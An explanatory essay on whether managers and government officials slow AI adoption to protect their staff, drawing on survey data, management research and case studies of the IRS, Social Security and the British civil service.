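Young workers may have fared worse than these averages. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which estimated that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. If that's right, companies are saving labour largely by hiring fewer people, which doesn't require dismissing anyone. A manager who wanted to avoid conflict would choose that method, and so would one who was fond of the existing staff.

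### Fewer managers with larger teams

Many of the positions that companies have recently cut were in management. In 2023 Mark Zuckerberg told many of Meta's managers to go back to doing the work themselves or leave. In 2024 Andy Jassy ordered Amazon's divisions to raise the ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15%. By August 2025 Google had 35% fewer managers in charge of very small teams than a year earlier, though many of those who had lost these positions stayed on in other roles.

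This is called flattening, which means removing layers of management so that each remaining manager has more people reporting directly to them. According to Gallup, the average American manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025. A few managers with very large teams raise the average, so a typical manager has fewer. The payroll company Gusto found a steeper change among small businesses, from just over three employees per manager in 2019 to nearly six in 2024. Much of this happened before companies used AI widely. Higher interest rates and the hiring spree of 2020–22 probably explain the start of the flattening better than AI does.

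Meta has since gone much further, setting up its applied AI engineering unit, which helps to improve the company's AI models, with 50 employees per manager (Zillman, 2026, *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss*). Such a ratio greatly reduces the number of managers needed. With seven people reporting to each manager, for example, 2,400 engineers would need 400 managers: 343 first-line managers, 49 above them, seven above those and one at the top. With 50 people per manager, they would need 49: 48 first-line managers and one boss.

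André Spicer, a management scholar whom Zillman interviewed, says that researchers have settled on seven people per manager, give or take a few. He points to the shoe retailer Zappos, which abolished job titles and managers in 2015 and later brought managers back. But he thinks AI might make flat structures less painful by handing out tasks and advising employees, work that middle managers usually do.

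LeadDev's *Meta's new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026) connects the unit with Zuckerberg's wider aim of "flattening teams". He also appears to want AI to reduce the number of ordinary employees. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Reuters report that he and his closest lieutenants drew up a plan called Project OT during a January retreat at his compound in Hawaii. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams of people would oversee it. According to the newsletter, Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60%.

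Project OT sounds much like Andreessen's founder who lets AI do the managing. It also fits Pinsonneault and Kraemer's finding that middle managers in city governments lose posts where top managers control the computers. None of these executives was protecting managers as a group. But removing layers of management does give the remaining managers more staff. A manager whose team grows from seven to 50 gains the subordinates that Parkinson's official wanted, but not the free time.

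### Agents and budgets as signs of rank

If managers value a large staff mainly because it shows how important they are, a large number of AI agents might serve the same purpose. There are a few signs of this. Early in 2026 Bob Sternfels, the head of the consultancy McKinsey, began to include some 20,000 AI agents alongside its 40,000 people when asked about the firm's size. But McKinsey advises companies on AI, which gave him a commercial reason to count the agents, and he was describing the whole firm rather than ranking its managers. There is no good evidence yet that employers base managers' pay or grades on how many agents they run. The number of agents is also a poor measure of a manager's importance, because a manager can split one job among ten agents in an afternoon.

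Control of spending on AI is a more plausible replacement. A department head who gives up ten clerks at $60,000 each and receives $600,000 for AI has the same budget as before, and so has a reason to resist only if they care about having people and not just about the budget. The company gains nothing from the exchange unless the AI gets more done than the clerks did.

But the money may go to someone else. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI in 33 countries and territories. Nearly half said AI agents already act across their workflows, yet few of them controlled the investment decisions. If even these executives don't control the budget, a head of claims or payroll is unlikely to get it in exchange for giving up staff.

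If AI spending became a sign of rank, managers would have the same reason to waste money on software that Williamson's managers had to waste it on clerks. Adoption figures would then rise without anyone's work getting easier.

### What the rival explanations predict

One possible reason companies have gained so little from AI is that managers protect their staff. Others could be that reorganisation is costly, that AI makes too many errors, that lawyers and security departments delay projects, or that workers refuse to use it. Which firms are likely to be slow depends on the reason.

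| Explanation | Large firms, compared with small | Owner-run firms, compared with professionally managed | Strong shareholder oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers protect staff | Slower | Faster | Speeds AI up |
| Reorganisation costs come first | Begin sooner, but old firms lose most at first | Unclear: more patience but less money | Slows AI down if shareholders are impatient |
| Too many errors | Depends on the task | No difference | No difference |
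| Security and law | Slower, above all in regulated industries | Somewhat faster | Slows AI down if shareholders fear lawsuits |
| Workers resist | Slower where unions are strong | Slower if owners feel loyal to staff | Speeds AI up |

The first row follows from Williamson's theory that managers overspend on staff when owners don't monitor them closely. A small firm also has few managers to obstruct anything.

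### Large and small firms

Large firms use AI more than small ones. In the figures Willison charts, the rate is 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and 23.3% for those with one to four. This appears to contradict the idea that layers of managers keep AI out.

The comparison overstates AI use in large firms, however, because a business counts as a user if anyone in it uses AI. Suppose each department has a 2% chance of using AI. A firm with five departments then has about a 10% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with 100 departments has an 87% chance. The large firm could count as a user even if almost all its managers were refusing AI.

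Bonney and colleagues report that 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Firms that used it in more functions, or invested more in running it, were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for both, Bonney and colleagues found no significant link between job cuts and employees' use of AI for their own tasks. A manager who wanted to protect a department's jobs would therefore let everyone draft emails with a chatbot but object to having AI run the invoicing. Most companies' use of AI does look like that. Tabarrok reports that 85% of firms using generative AI named writing or editing documents and emails among its biggest uses.

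But shallow use also fits the other explanations. An employee can check an email in seconds, so errors matter little, and using a chatbot requires no reorganisation and little legal work. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives of large firms, who have the most layers of managers below them, expect AI to reduce employment more than executives of small firms do. This doesn't show whether managers resist, because the executives may be overestimating what their managers will let them do, or they may know that their managers will cooperate.

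Most of the smallest businesses have no manager apart from the owner. Their rate of 23.3% is slightly above the 21.1% for businesses with five to nine employees, where an owner might first hire a supervisor. The gap is only about two points, and the smallest group presumably includes many consultants and designers who work at a computer all day, so the gap is weak evidence that managers obstruct technology.

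### Founders, heirs and hired managers

The Census Bureau publishes its results by company size, industry and place but not by ownership, so the evidence on ownership comes mostly from studies of earlier technologies and other kinds of innovation.

In *The Family Innovator's Dilemma* (2013), the management scholars Andreas König, Nadine Kammerlander and Albrecht Enders argued that family influence both helps and hinders a company facing a radically new technology. A controlling family meets less political resistance inside the company and depends less on outside investors. But it is attached to the existing business, and its ideas about how the business works tend to be rigid. On this theory, a family firm might be slow to take AI seriously and then install it quickly. The argument is theoretical and can't be used to estimate a typical delay.

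*Doing More with Less* (2016), by Patricio Duran and colleagues, combined 108 studies and found that family firms spent less on innovation than other firms but got more out of what they spent. This is roughly what one would expect if owners watch their own money closely. But the studies measured things like research spending, patents and new products, and a company can invent a great deal while refusing to automate its own back office.

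In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored the management practices of 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They found that firms that had passed control to the founder's eldest son were especially badly run, perhaps because an heir has an owner's incentive to save money but may not know how. Firms whose family owners hired an outsider as manager did not have this problem.

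Owners may also protect jobs. Andrea Bassanini and colleagues found in 2013 that French family firms paid their workers less than other firms did but dismissed fewer of them. If a family keeps ten unneeded clerks out of loyalty, its company may be slow to adopt AI. An outsider would probably blame the managers, though they aren't cheating the shareholders.

The most aggressive recent examples of leaders pushing AI have been founders. Lütke, von Ahn and Zuckerberg each founded or co-founded their companies and hold shares with extra votes, which is consistent with the idea that a strong owner can force AI past reluctant managers. But all three run technology companies, where employees know the tools and investors reward talk of AI, and JPMorgan Chase has taken a similar line without a founder. The age of the people in charge could matter as much as their ownership. Yotzov and colleagues found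 that British firms with older directors were less likely to use AI, even after allowing for size, productivity, wages and industry.

### Whether closer oversight speeds innovation

Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales found in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (2013) that American companies in which institutional investors held more shares innovated more, judging by their patents. This could be because large investors stop lazy managers from avoiding difficult work. If so, these investors should matter most where competition is weak, since strong competition would already push managers to work hard.

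Aghion and his co-authors found that companies with more institutional ownership tended to innovate more, especially where competition was strong. Chief executives at these companies were also less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits. The researchers concluded that managers risk dismissal if a new technology fails, and that well-informed investors reassure them by recognising when a failure is due to bad luck.

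The study looked at patents rather than labour-saving technology, and it ended long before chatbots were on sale. But the result suggests that a manager who turns down AI may be afraid of being blamed if the project fails, in which case threatening him would make matters worse. It also complicates the lesson of the takeover laws, because although removing the threat of a takeover made managers passive, protecting them from punishment for an honest failure seems to have helped.

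### The productivity J-curve

A company often has to spend money on a new technology before it gains anything, and its productivity may fall for a time. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021 because a graph of it dips before it climbs. They attribute the pattern partly to accounting. Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million a year. It takes ten of them off their usual work to redesign procedures around AI, and output falls to $9 million, or from $100,000 to $90,000 per employee. The new procedures may be worth $1 million or more, but the company's accounts do not show them as output. Two years later the procedures lift output to $11.5 million, and productivity seems to leap. The company did better in the first year than its accounts showed, and part of the third-year gain is a return on that earlier work.

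McElheran (2026) and her co-authors looked for such a pattern in American manufacturing, using surveys for 2017 and 2021 that they designed with the Census Bureau. Factories that took up AI for production became less productive and less profitable at first. They also bought more robots and accumulated half-finished goods, which suggests that the new methods disrupted the flow of work. Those that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later on, but this result covers only survivors and so leaves out any that AI helped to ruin.

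The losses were concentrated among older businesses. Roughly a third of the losses there occurred because factories dropped established management practices, such as tracking performance against targets, when they adopted AI. Managers were therefore part of what made the factories work, which counts against the idea that simply removing managers brings gains.

Employment fell at the factories McElheran studied during the painful early period of AI adoption, before the benefits arrived. This suggests that their managers were not determined to protect staff. The factories used AI to run machines and inspect products, mostly before language models worked well, so the pattern may not hold in offices.

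The J-curve explains the experience of companies that have reorganised, but it doesn't directly explain why 64% of American users changed nothing, since the dip begins only once a company reorganises. They may be putting off reorganising because they expect the dip. A head of department who will be judged on this year's results has good reason to leave the reorganisation to her successor, whether or not she cares how many people work for her.

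### Errors, lawyers and reluctant workers

Errors have led some companies to resume hiring. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for the work again. Siemiatkowski is a co-founder and had been one of AI's loudest promoters, so he is very unlikely to have wanted the software to fail. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a company that gave up on AI in 2025 may be judging it by outdated results.

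Unreliable output should keep AI out of work where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot, in large and small firms alike. Bonney and colleagues found that firms used AI most often in sales and marketing, followed by business strategy and information technology, and least often in distribution, production and sourcing. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped employees with tasks and had neither replaced nor created any tasks.

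In IBM's survey, 75% of executives said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. That figure may overstate the problem, because IBM sells software for managing such risks and its respondents work at companies likely to have compliance departments. Gallup found that 29% of employees in finance use AI every day, a share that only the technology industry exceeds. If law and security were the main obstacle, banks would be expected to lag behind. But banks may be using AI for emails and keeping it away from lending decisions, and the surveys don't distinguish between these uses.

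Workers have more obvious reasons than managers to dislike AI. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 18% of American employees thought technology was likely to replace their job within five years, rising to 23% where the employer had adopted AI. Among employees who had access to AI but didn't use it, the most common reason, given by 46%, was that they preferred to work as they always had, while about four in ten mentioned ethics or privacy (Hoodline, 2026). Fear of being replaced may therefore not be what keeps most of them from using it.

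### What managers' support is worth

Managers use AI more than the people they manage. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) found that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of senior leaders used it at least a few times a week, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of employees who manage nobody. Part of the gap exists because managers work at desks. The gap is smaller in organisations that provide AI tools, where 67% of leaders, 52% of managers and 46% of other employees used AI that often (Gallup, 2026). A manager who writes reports with AI can still oppose a system that would halve their department.

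Employees also sometimes use AI without waiting for permission. In the winter of 2025–26, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of American firms, while only 18% of firms said they used it in a business function. Bonney and colleagues confirm that workers sometimes use AI at firms that don't use it in any business function. A manager who wanted to keep AI out of such a firm might not know that employees were already using it.

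Gallup's figures allow a rough estimate of how much managers could be holding back. Where the employer has adopted AI, 36% of employees strongly agree that their manager supports their team's use of it, and 78% of those employees use it frequently. Among the rest, 44% do. The average for these organisations is therefore

0.36 × 78% + 0.64 × 44% ≈ 56%

If every manager strongly supported AI, and if that support fully explained the difference in use, frequent use in organisations that have adopted AI would rise from 56% to 78%. About half of American employees work for such organisations, so the national figure would rise by about 11 points, from 32% to 43%.

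The true effect is probably smaller, because managers are more likely to support AI where it is useful, and employees who like AI may give their managers more credit for supporting it. Managers who don't strongly support AI include the overworked and the unconvinced, as well as any who were alarmed about job losses, like those in Merritt and colleagues' experiment. Still, 11 points would be a large change for anyone selling AI to companies. But the estimate covers only uses of AI that have little to do with job cuts. Nobody has measured how often managers have stopped AI from taking over a whole function, which managers who wanted to keep staff would have the most reason to resist.

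## AI in government: staff cuts, orders from above and slow projects

Governments publish more than companies do about their AI projects, and auditors can make officials explain why a project is late. If bureau heads were holding AI back to protect their staff, these records might contain evidence of it. The American records have become harder to interpret since 2025, because the White House has ordered agencies to adopt AI while pushing hundreds of thousands of employees to leave.

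### What the American inventories count

An executive order of December 2020 first required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending for the president, combines the lists. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 1,757 uses in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the rise at 69%, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024. This 2024 figure is presumably higher because agencies added late entries to that year's list. The Brookings paper also puts the 2025 total at five times that of 2023.

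These totals make the growth look faster than it was. NASA's count rose from about 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a fifth of the increase that OMB reported. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the lists for Brookings, told FedScoop that the rise probably reflected both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA". Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses had reached a pilot or regular operation. Each use also counts once, whether it is a tool that summarises one office's meetings or a system that answers millions of calls.

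Even so, agencies were adopting AI before the current administration told them to. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

### Orders to adopt, and fewer people to do it

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered OMB to revise the previous administration's AI guidance. OMB issued a new memorandum in April, with a title that begins "Accelerating Federal Use of AI" (Federal Reserve, *AI Use Case Inventory*, 2026). In June 2026 Trump told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

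OPM, the government's personnel office, has promoted AI as well. In August 2026 it advised agencies that software for evaluating job applicants probably does not need the extra checks for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70% of OPM's own staff already use language models. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm.

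An agency head who openly refused AI would now be disobeying the president. But the White House doesn't know which projects would save the most work, and an agency can satisfy it with a long list of small ones.

The government's civilian workforce shrank by 12% between September 2024 and January 2026, from 2,313,216 to 2,035,344, according to the OPM data in Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce*. Most of the departures were formally voluntary, though the government had offered months of paid leave to people who agreed to resign.

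The size of the cuts doesn't seem to have depended on how much of a department's work AI could do. If AI had made the cuts possible, the largest would presumably have come where software could take over the most clerical work. GAO found that the Department of Education lost over 45% of its staff and the Department of Homeland Security about 1%. Trump wanted to close the Department of Education and needed Homeland Security to enforce his immigration policy.

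The government also lost many of the people who install software. Nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees left, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). Newhouse (2026) reports in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* that by August 2026 OPM was telling agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans.

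### What auditors say is in the way

GAO asked 12 agencies what made generative AI hard to use. Ten named existing federal policy, such as the rules on data privacy. Agencies also mentioned a shortage of technical resources and money. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* mentions gaps in talent and complicated costs as difficulties in buying AI.

None of these obstacles is a manager's wish for a large staff, but few managers would admit to that wish to an auditor. A manager could also use a privacy rule as an excuse. But American law makes it a crime to disclose tax returns without authority, so an official who won't let staff paste them into a chatbot may be obeying the law.

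### The Internal Revenue Service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, is the best-documented case. It listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 by June 2025, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). Some of the apparent growth came from finding older projects, but the agency had started 84 of the 126 within the previous three years. The agency intended 59 of the 126 uses to make its own operations more efficient, 43 to catch fraud and unpaid tax, and 24 to serve taxpayers.

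The IRS's automated phone and chat services handled about 5 million taxpayer sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025. Other projects reduce the need for staff more directly. The IRS still runs a business tax system written in a programming language about 60 years old, and it is using AI to explain the code and draft a modern replacement. Officials openly listed needing fewer people who know the old language as one of the project's aims.

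Then the IRS lost more than a quarter of its staff in a year.

| Date | Technology | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Chief technology officer's AI team supports 11 projects | About 102,000 employees |
| By May 2025 | Team has paused or dropped 10 of the 11; contract for scanning paper returns ends | Half of that team has gone |
| June 2025 | 126 AI uses, 77 of them still in development | Purchasing office has lost over 40% of its staff |
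| January 2026 | IT department 42% smaller after departures and reassignments | About 74,000 employees |
| February 2026 | New rules for overseeing AI | 1,173 employees moved to taxpayer services against their will |

The cuts therefore came before most of the technology was ready. Some of the 77 projects still in development depended on people who had just left. The unit that does most of the agency's data research told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. Some were experts the agency had dismissed because they were still on probation, when employees are easiest to fire. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost over three-quarters of its staff.

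Purchasing rules also caused delays. About 80% of the AI projects involved contractors, and the Treasury Department, which the IRS belongs to, began to require its secretary's approval for every new contract. Officials said they could renew the contract for one data platform only six months at a time, and had to justify each renewal. The IRS also cancelled a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it. Users said the cancelled tool had advantages over the other translation tool, such as letting them improve its glossary of tax terms.

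AI and staff turned out to depend on each other, which a simple plan to replace one with the other overlooks. One official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for choosing which returns to audit, because it might have no one left to carry out the audits. Fewer audits also mean fewer results for training the next model.

### What happened to the service

The 2026 filing season went better than many people had feared. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers inside the IRS and reports directly to Congress, mainly credited the agency's improved technology. By mid-April the IRS had processed 138.6 million individual returns, slightly more than the year before, according to the Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026). Taxpayers had filed about 98% of the returns electronically, so most went through without an employee handling them. This automation came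 largely from decades of work on electronic filing, and chatbots contributed little to it.

People who needed an employee did much worse. Staff answered 59% of calls to the main lines and 34% of calls to the others, or about 48% overall. They answered 19% of calls to the line for people whose returns the IRS had stopped for suspected identity theft. Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for the IRS to resolve their cases, though the wait was almost as long in 2023, before the cuts.

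The cuts were only one reason for the unanswered calls. The Advocate had herself recommended moving staff from the phones to letters and unresolved cases, because in 2023 phone staff had spent up to 34% of their phone time waiting for a call. But she said the agency had too few people and too little technology to do both jobs well, and warned that a "digital-first" service must not become "digital-only".

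The IRS filled some of the gaps with its own senior staff. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the agency, reported in its *Snapshot Report* (2026) that 639 of the 1,173 employees moved to taxpayer services held grades GS-13 to GS-15, which are usual for supervisors and specialists. Many of them were to answer calls, normally GS-5 to GS-9 work, and they kept their old pay.

### Who objected

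The strongest support for the cuts came from senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in May 2025 that it was "not a big leap to do much more with less", and that better technology and the "AI boom" would help the IRS collect tax (Government Executive, 2025). Frank Bisignano, who runs the IRS and the Social Security Administration, told senators in April 2026 that the IRS had achieved "less people and better results", according to FedScoop's *IRS chief tells receptive Republicans, doubting Democrats that tech spurred ‘most successful* (2026).

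Managers below Bisignano disagreed. They named staffing gaps as one of the two greatest risks to the filing season in an internal analysis of December 2025, and he replied in an interview that there was "no staffing shortage here" (Government Executive, 2026). The managers' warning doesn't show whether they wanted larger departments or were responding to the unanswered letters. The results partly support both sides, since returns were processed smoothly but callers could not get through.

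Legislators divided mostly by party. Thomson Reuters' *Bessent Defends Proposed $1.4B IRS Budget Cut* reports that the Republican senator Jon Husted said he had used technology in Ohio's state government to "reduce head count and improve outcomes". Senators complained in the Senate Finance Committee's *Letter to Acting Commissioner Bessent on Audit Fairness* that the administration was promising AI as a substitute for experienced staff while proposing to cut the IRS's technology funding by 37%. The Democratic congressman Jimmy Panetta said his constituents were reporting long lines for assistance and slow work, according to Government Executive (2026). But the Republican congressman Steve Womack also questioned whether the IRS could find $2.5 billion of efficiencies.

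Unions had less influence than people often assume. Federal employees cannot strike or negotiate their wages, but their unions bargain over matters such as discipline, leave and overtime. In March 2025 Trump issued an order ending that bargaining right for more than a million federal employees, according to Michigan Public (2025). The order was later extended to about 120 technology-related employees at the Department of Education, whose union protested, FedScoop reports.

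Courts did more to stop the cuts. Their orders led the IRS to cancel about 1,600 layoffs, including 489 in its IT department, where blocking the layoffs may have helped the agency's work on AI.

### Social Security did it in the other order

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, installed its new technology before it lost staff. It began using a new telephone system in August 2024. The system's chatbot answers 74 common questions, and callers can complete some requests without an employee. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 financial year and 2.9 million a month in 2025, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). The 2025 figure was about half of the calls the agency served.

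Between October 2024 and June 2025, the number of employees available to answer the national line fell by 13%, from about 4,700 to just over 4,000. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees from its local offices to the phones each day, and the average wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 that month. The chatbot was already running, so the extra staff probably explain most of the shorter wait.

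The agency's figure for the average wait was accurate by its own definition, but it counted everyone who accepted a callback as having waited zero minutes. By September 2025 the official average was 7 minutes. Callers who stayed on the line until an employee answered had waited 19 minutes on average, and those who accepted a callback had waited just over an hour. About 25 million calls that year ended without service.

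The agency and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had requested the audit, each used the parts that supported their position. The agency's press release was titled *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Warren said that Bisignano had lied about waiting times, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

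Some of the waiting may have shifted to other services. Employees in local offices said that the reassignments had made those waits longer, according to WBHM's *Efforts to shrink Social Security’s phone wait times are putting a strain*. The agency's management told the auditors that it had found no major problem, but the auditors didn't check whether that was true.

### British plans and British numbers

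British ministers announced a smaller civil service and savings from AI, but by mid-2026 the civil service had grown. In March 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said departments would cut their administrative budgets by 15% by the end of the decade, and that about 10,000 jobs could go. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said nobody should spend substantial time on a task that digital technology or AI could do better, faster and to the same standard.

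The government's main evidence was a trial in late 2024 that gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. If every civil servant saved as much, and departments could turn all of that time into job cuts, the saving would equal about 30,000 posts. But participants estimated their own savings, and a manager cannot cut one post by combining 26 minutes from each of 17 people who all do different jobs.

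The Department for Business and Trade examined its own pilot, with 1,000 licences, more closely. It used surveys, diaries and interviews, and timed a small number of employees on set tasks. Copilot users made slides faster but less well, and analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are a poor guide to current software, but they show that an official in 2025 could have had good reason to doubt the promised savings.

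That department has since begun an "AI-enabled" restructure. Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) objects to changes made "by stealth" and argues that the government should involve staff in reform rather than impose it on them. The department's leaders seem to have been keener on AI than its own published evaluation justified.

The civil service had 524,000 employees in the figures published in June 2026, and its full-time equivalent staffing was the highest since 2005, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (2026). Much of the growth since 2016 came from work that politicians created by leaving the European Union, and then from the pandemic, so it isn't clear support for Parkinson's Law, which holds that bureaucracies grow regardless of their workload. The total also doesn't show whether a department that installed AI kept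 people it no longer needed.

Politicians have kept calling for staff cuts. The cabinet's July 2026 plan for a smaller and more strategic civil service was part of a transfer of power to local areas, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says* (2026). (The Burnham in the headline is a present-day politician, not the author of *The Managerial Revolution*.) Moving work to local government would shrink the civil service even if nobody used AI.

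Outside experts doubt that ministers have planned these cuts properly. The Institute for Government's *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* argues that the new chancellor has to back up his announcements. The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, wants the Treasury and the Cabinet Office to plan the workforce better, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (2026).

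The open resistance comes from a union of civil servants who, unlike their American counterparts, can strike. In October 2026, the Public and Commercial Services Union prepared to ballot about 170,000 members on a strike. Kaye (2026) reports in *The Re:View 16 October 2026* that its demands included a 10% pay rise, guarantees against compulsory redundancies and an end to "damaging job-cut programmes".

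At least one senior official plans to shrink his own organisation, including its management. Joe Griffin, the Scottish Government's most senior civil servant, wants a smaller service in which some posts, including leadership positions, will stay empty when people leave, according to Civil Service World's *Scottish Government* (2026). He may have had little choice about the savings.

### Whether officials stalled AI to keep their staff

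GAO's account of the IRS, the most detailed available, contains no case of an official delaying AI to protect a department. Officials complained that they lacked data scientists, contracts and permission to hire. Several said they wanted to use more AI.

This evidence has a bias, however. GAO mostly interviewed people who run or oversee AI projects, and they gain influence when AI spreads. They resemble the British Treasury's mechanisers more than the head of a large processing centre. GAO also did not investigate motives. The agency's list omitted the expected benefit to the agency for more than a quarter of the projects, which could be carelessness or could help a manager avoid promising a saving.

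The IRS's project to scan paper returns shows how hard it is to tell whether managers are resisting technology that would cut their staff. The agency expected scanning to make up for some of its lost staff, but the project was already late before the 2026 tax season, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts*. Officials also could not say how many people they would need to process returns. The main scanning contract had ended in May 2025, and the agency was renewing a temporary one month by month, as FedScoop reports. Nobody could have made a reliable staffing estimate under those conditions, so the lack of one doesn't show that officials were hiding surplus posts.

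The staff cuts also don't show whether managers resist technology that would shrink their staff, because the managers lost the posts whether or not they adopted it. Suppose the head of a benefits office has 100 employees, and software could do the work of 30. Normally she might refuse it to keep those posts. If the government cuts 30 posts anyway, refusing the software no longer protects them, and she needs it to get through the work. If she adopts it, her superiors may wrongly take this as evidence that she never minded losing staff.

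Cuts imposed from above can also make managers resist technology. An office head who expects another round has a reason to hide what the software can do, since any hours it frees could be used to justify more cuts next year. That fear would be reasonable at the IRS. Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026) reports that the agency planned in spring 2026 to cut nearly 4,000 more posts and use technology to make up the difference.

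A government could test the theory by giving the same software to similar offices and letting half of them, chosen at random, keep any posts the software frees up and use them for other work. The other offices would lose those posts. If managers protect their staff, the offices that keep their posts should adopt the software faster and report larger savings. Officials who doubt the software or fear breaking privacy law would be equally slow in both groups.

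### When officials refuse the people at the top

Some people see officials' resistance as the problem that AI should solve. Voters elect politicians to change policy, and an official who quietly obstructs those politicians has no mandate. Renn expects AI to give presidents more control over the bureaucracy, but he worries about concentrating power at the top. The British party Reform UK bases its plans for the civil service on distrust of it. Civil Service World's *Reform UK have decided the civil service is not to be trusted* (2026) calls those plans groupthink driven by fear.

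The opposing argument is that officials sometimes protect the law or the public from their superiors. In April 2025 the acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, decided to leave after the Treasury agreed to give immigration authorities access to tax information. Her decision had nothing to do with how many people reported to her. *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the left-leaning think tank CBPP, criticizes the administration for carrying out most of its staff cuts before Congress had finished deciding how much to spend on federal employees. If Congress has funded a service, an official who keeps it running against a minister's or president's wishes may be carrying out the elected legislature's decision.

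Resistance is easier to defend as a check on power when an official refuses openly in writing and gives a legal reason, because a court or legislature can then decide who is right. An official who keeps asking for another security review doesn't give them that chance, even if the motive is admirable.

AI could weaken government employees' ability to check abuses of power. A leader who wants to misuse tax records today needs employees to find and hand them over, and any of them might refuse or tell Congress. The IRS already uses AI to flag unusual activity by people inside its computer systems. This protects taxpayers from employees who snoop, but the same software could help a leader find an employee who warned a journalist.
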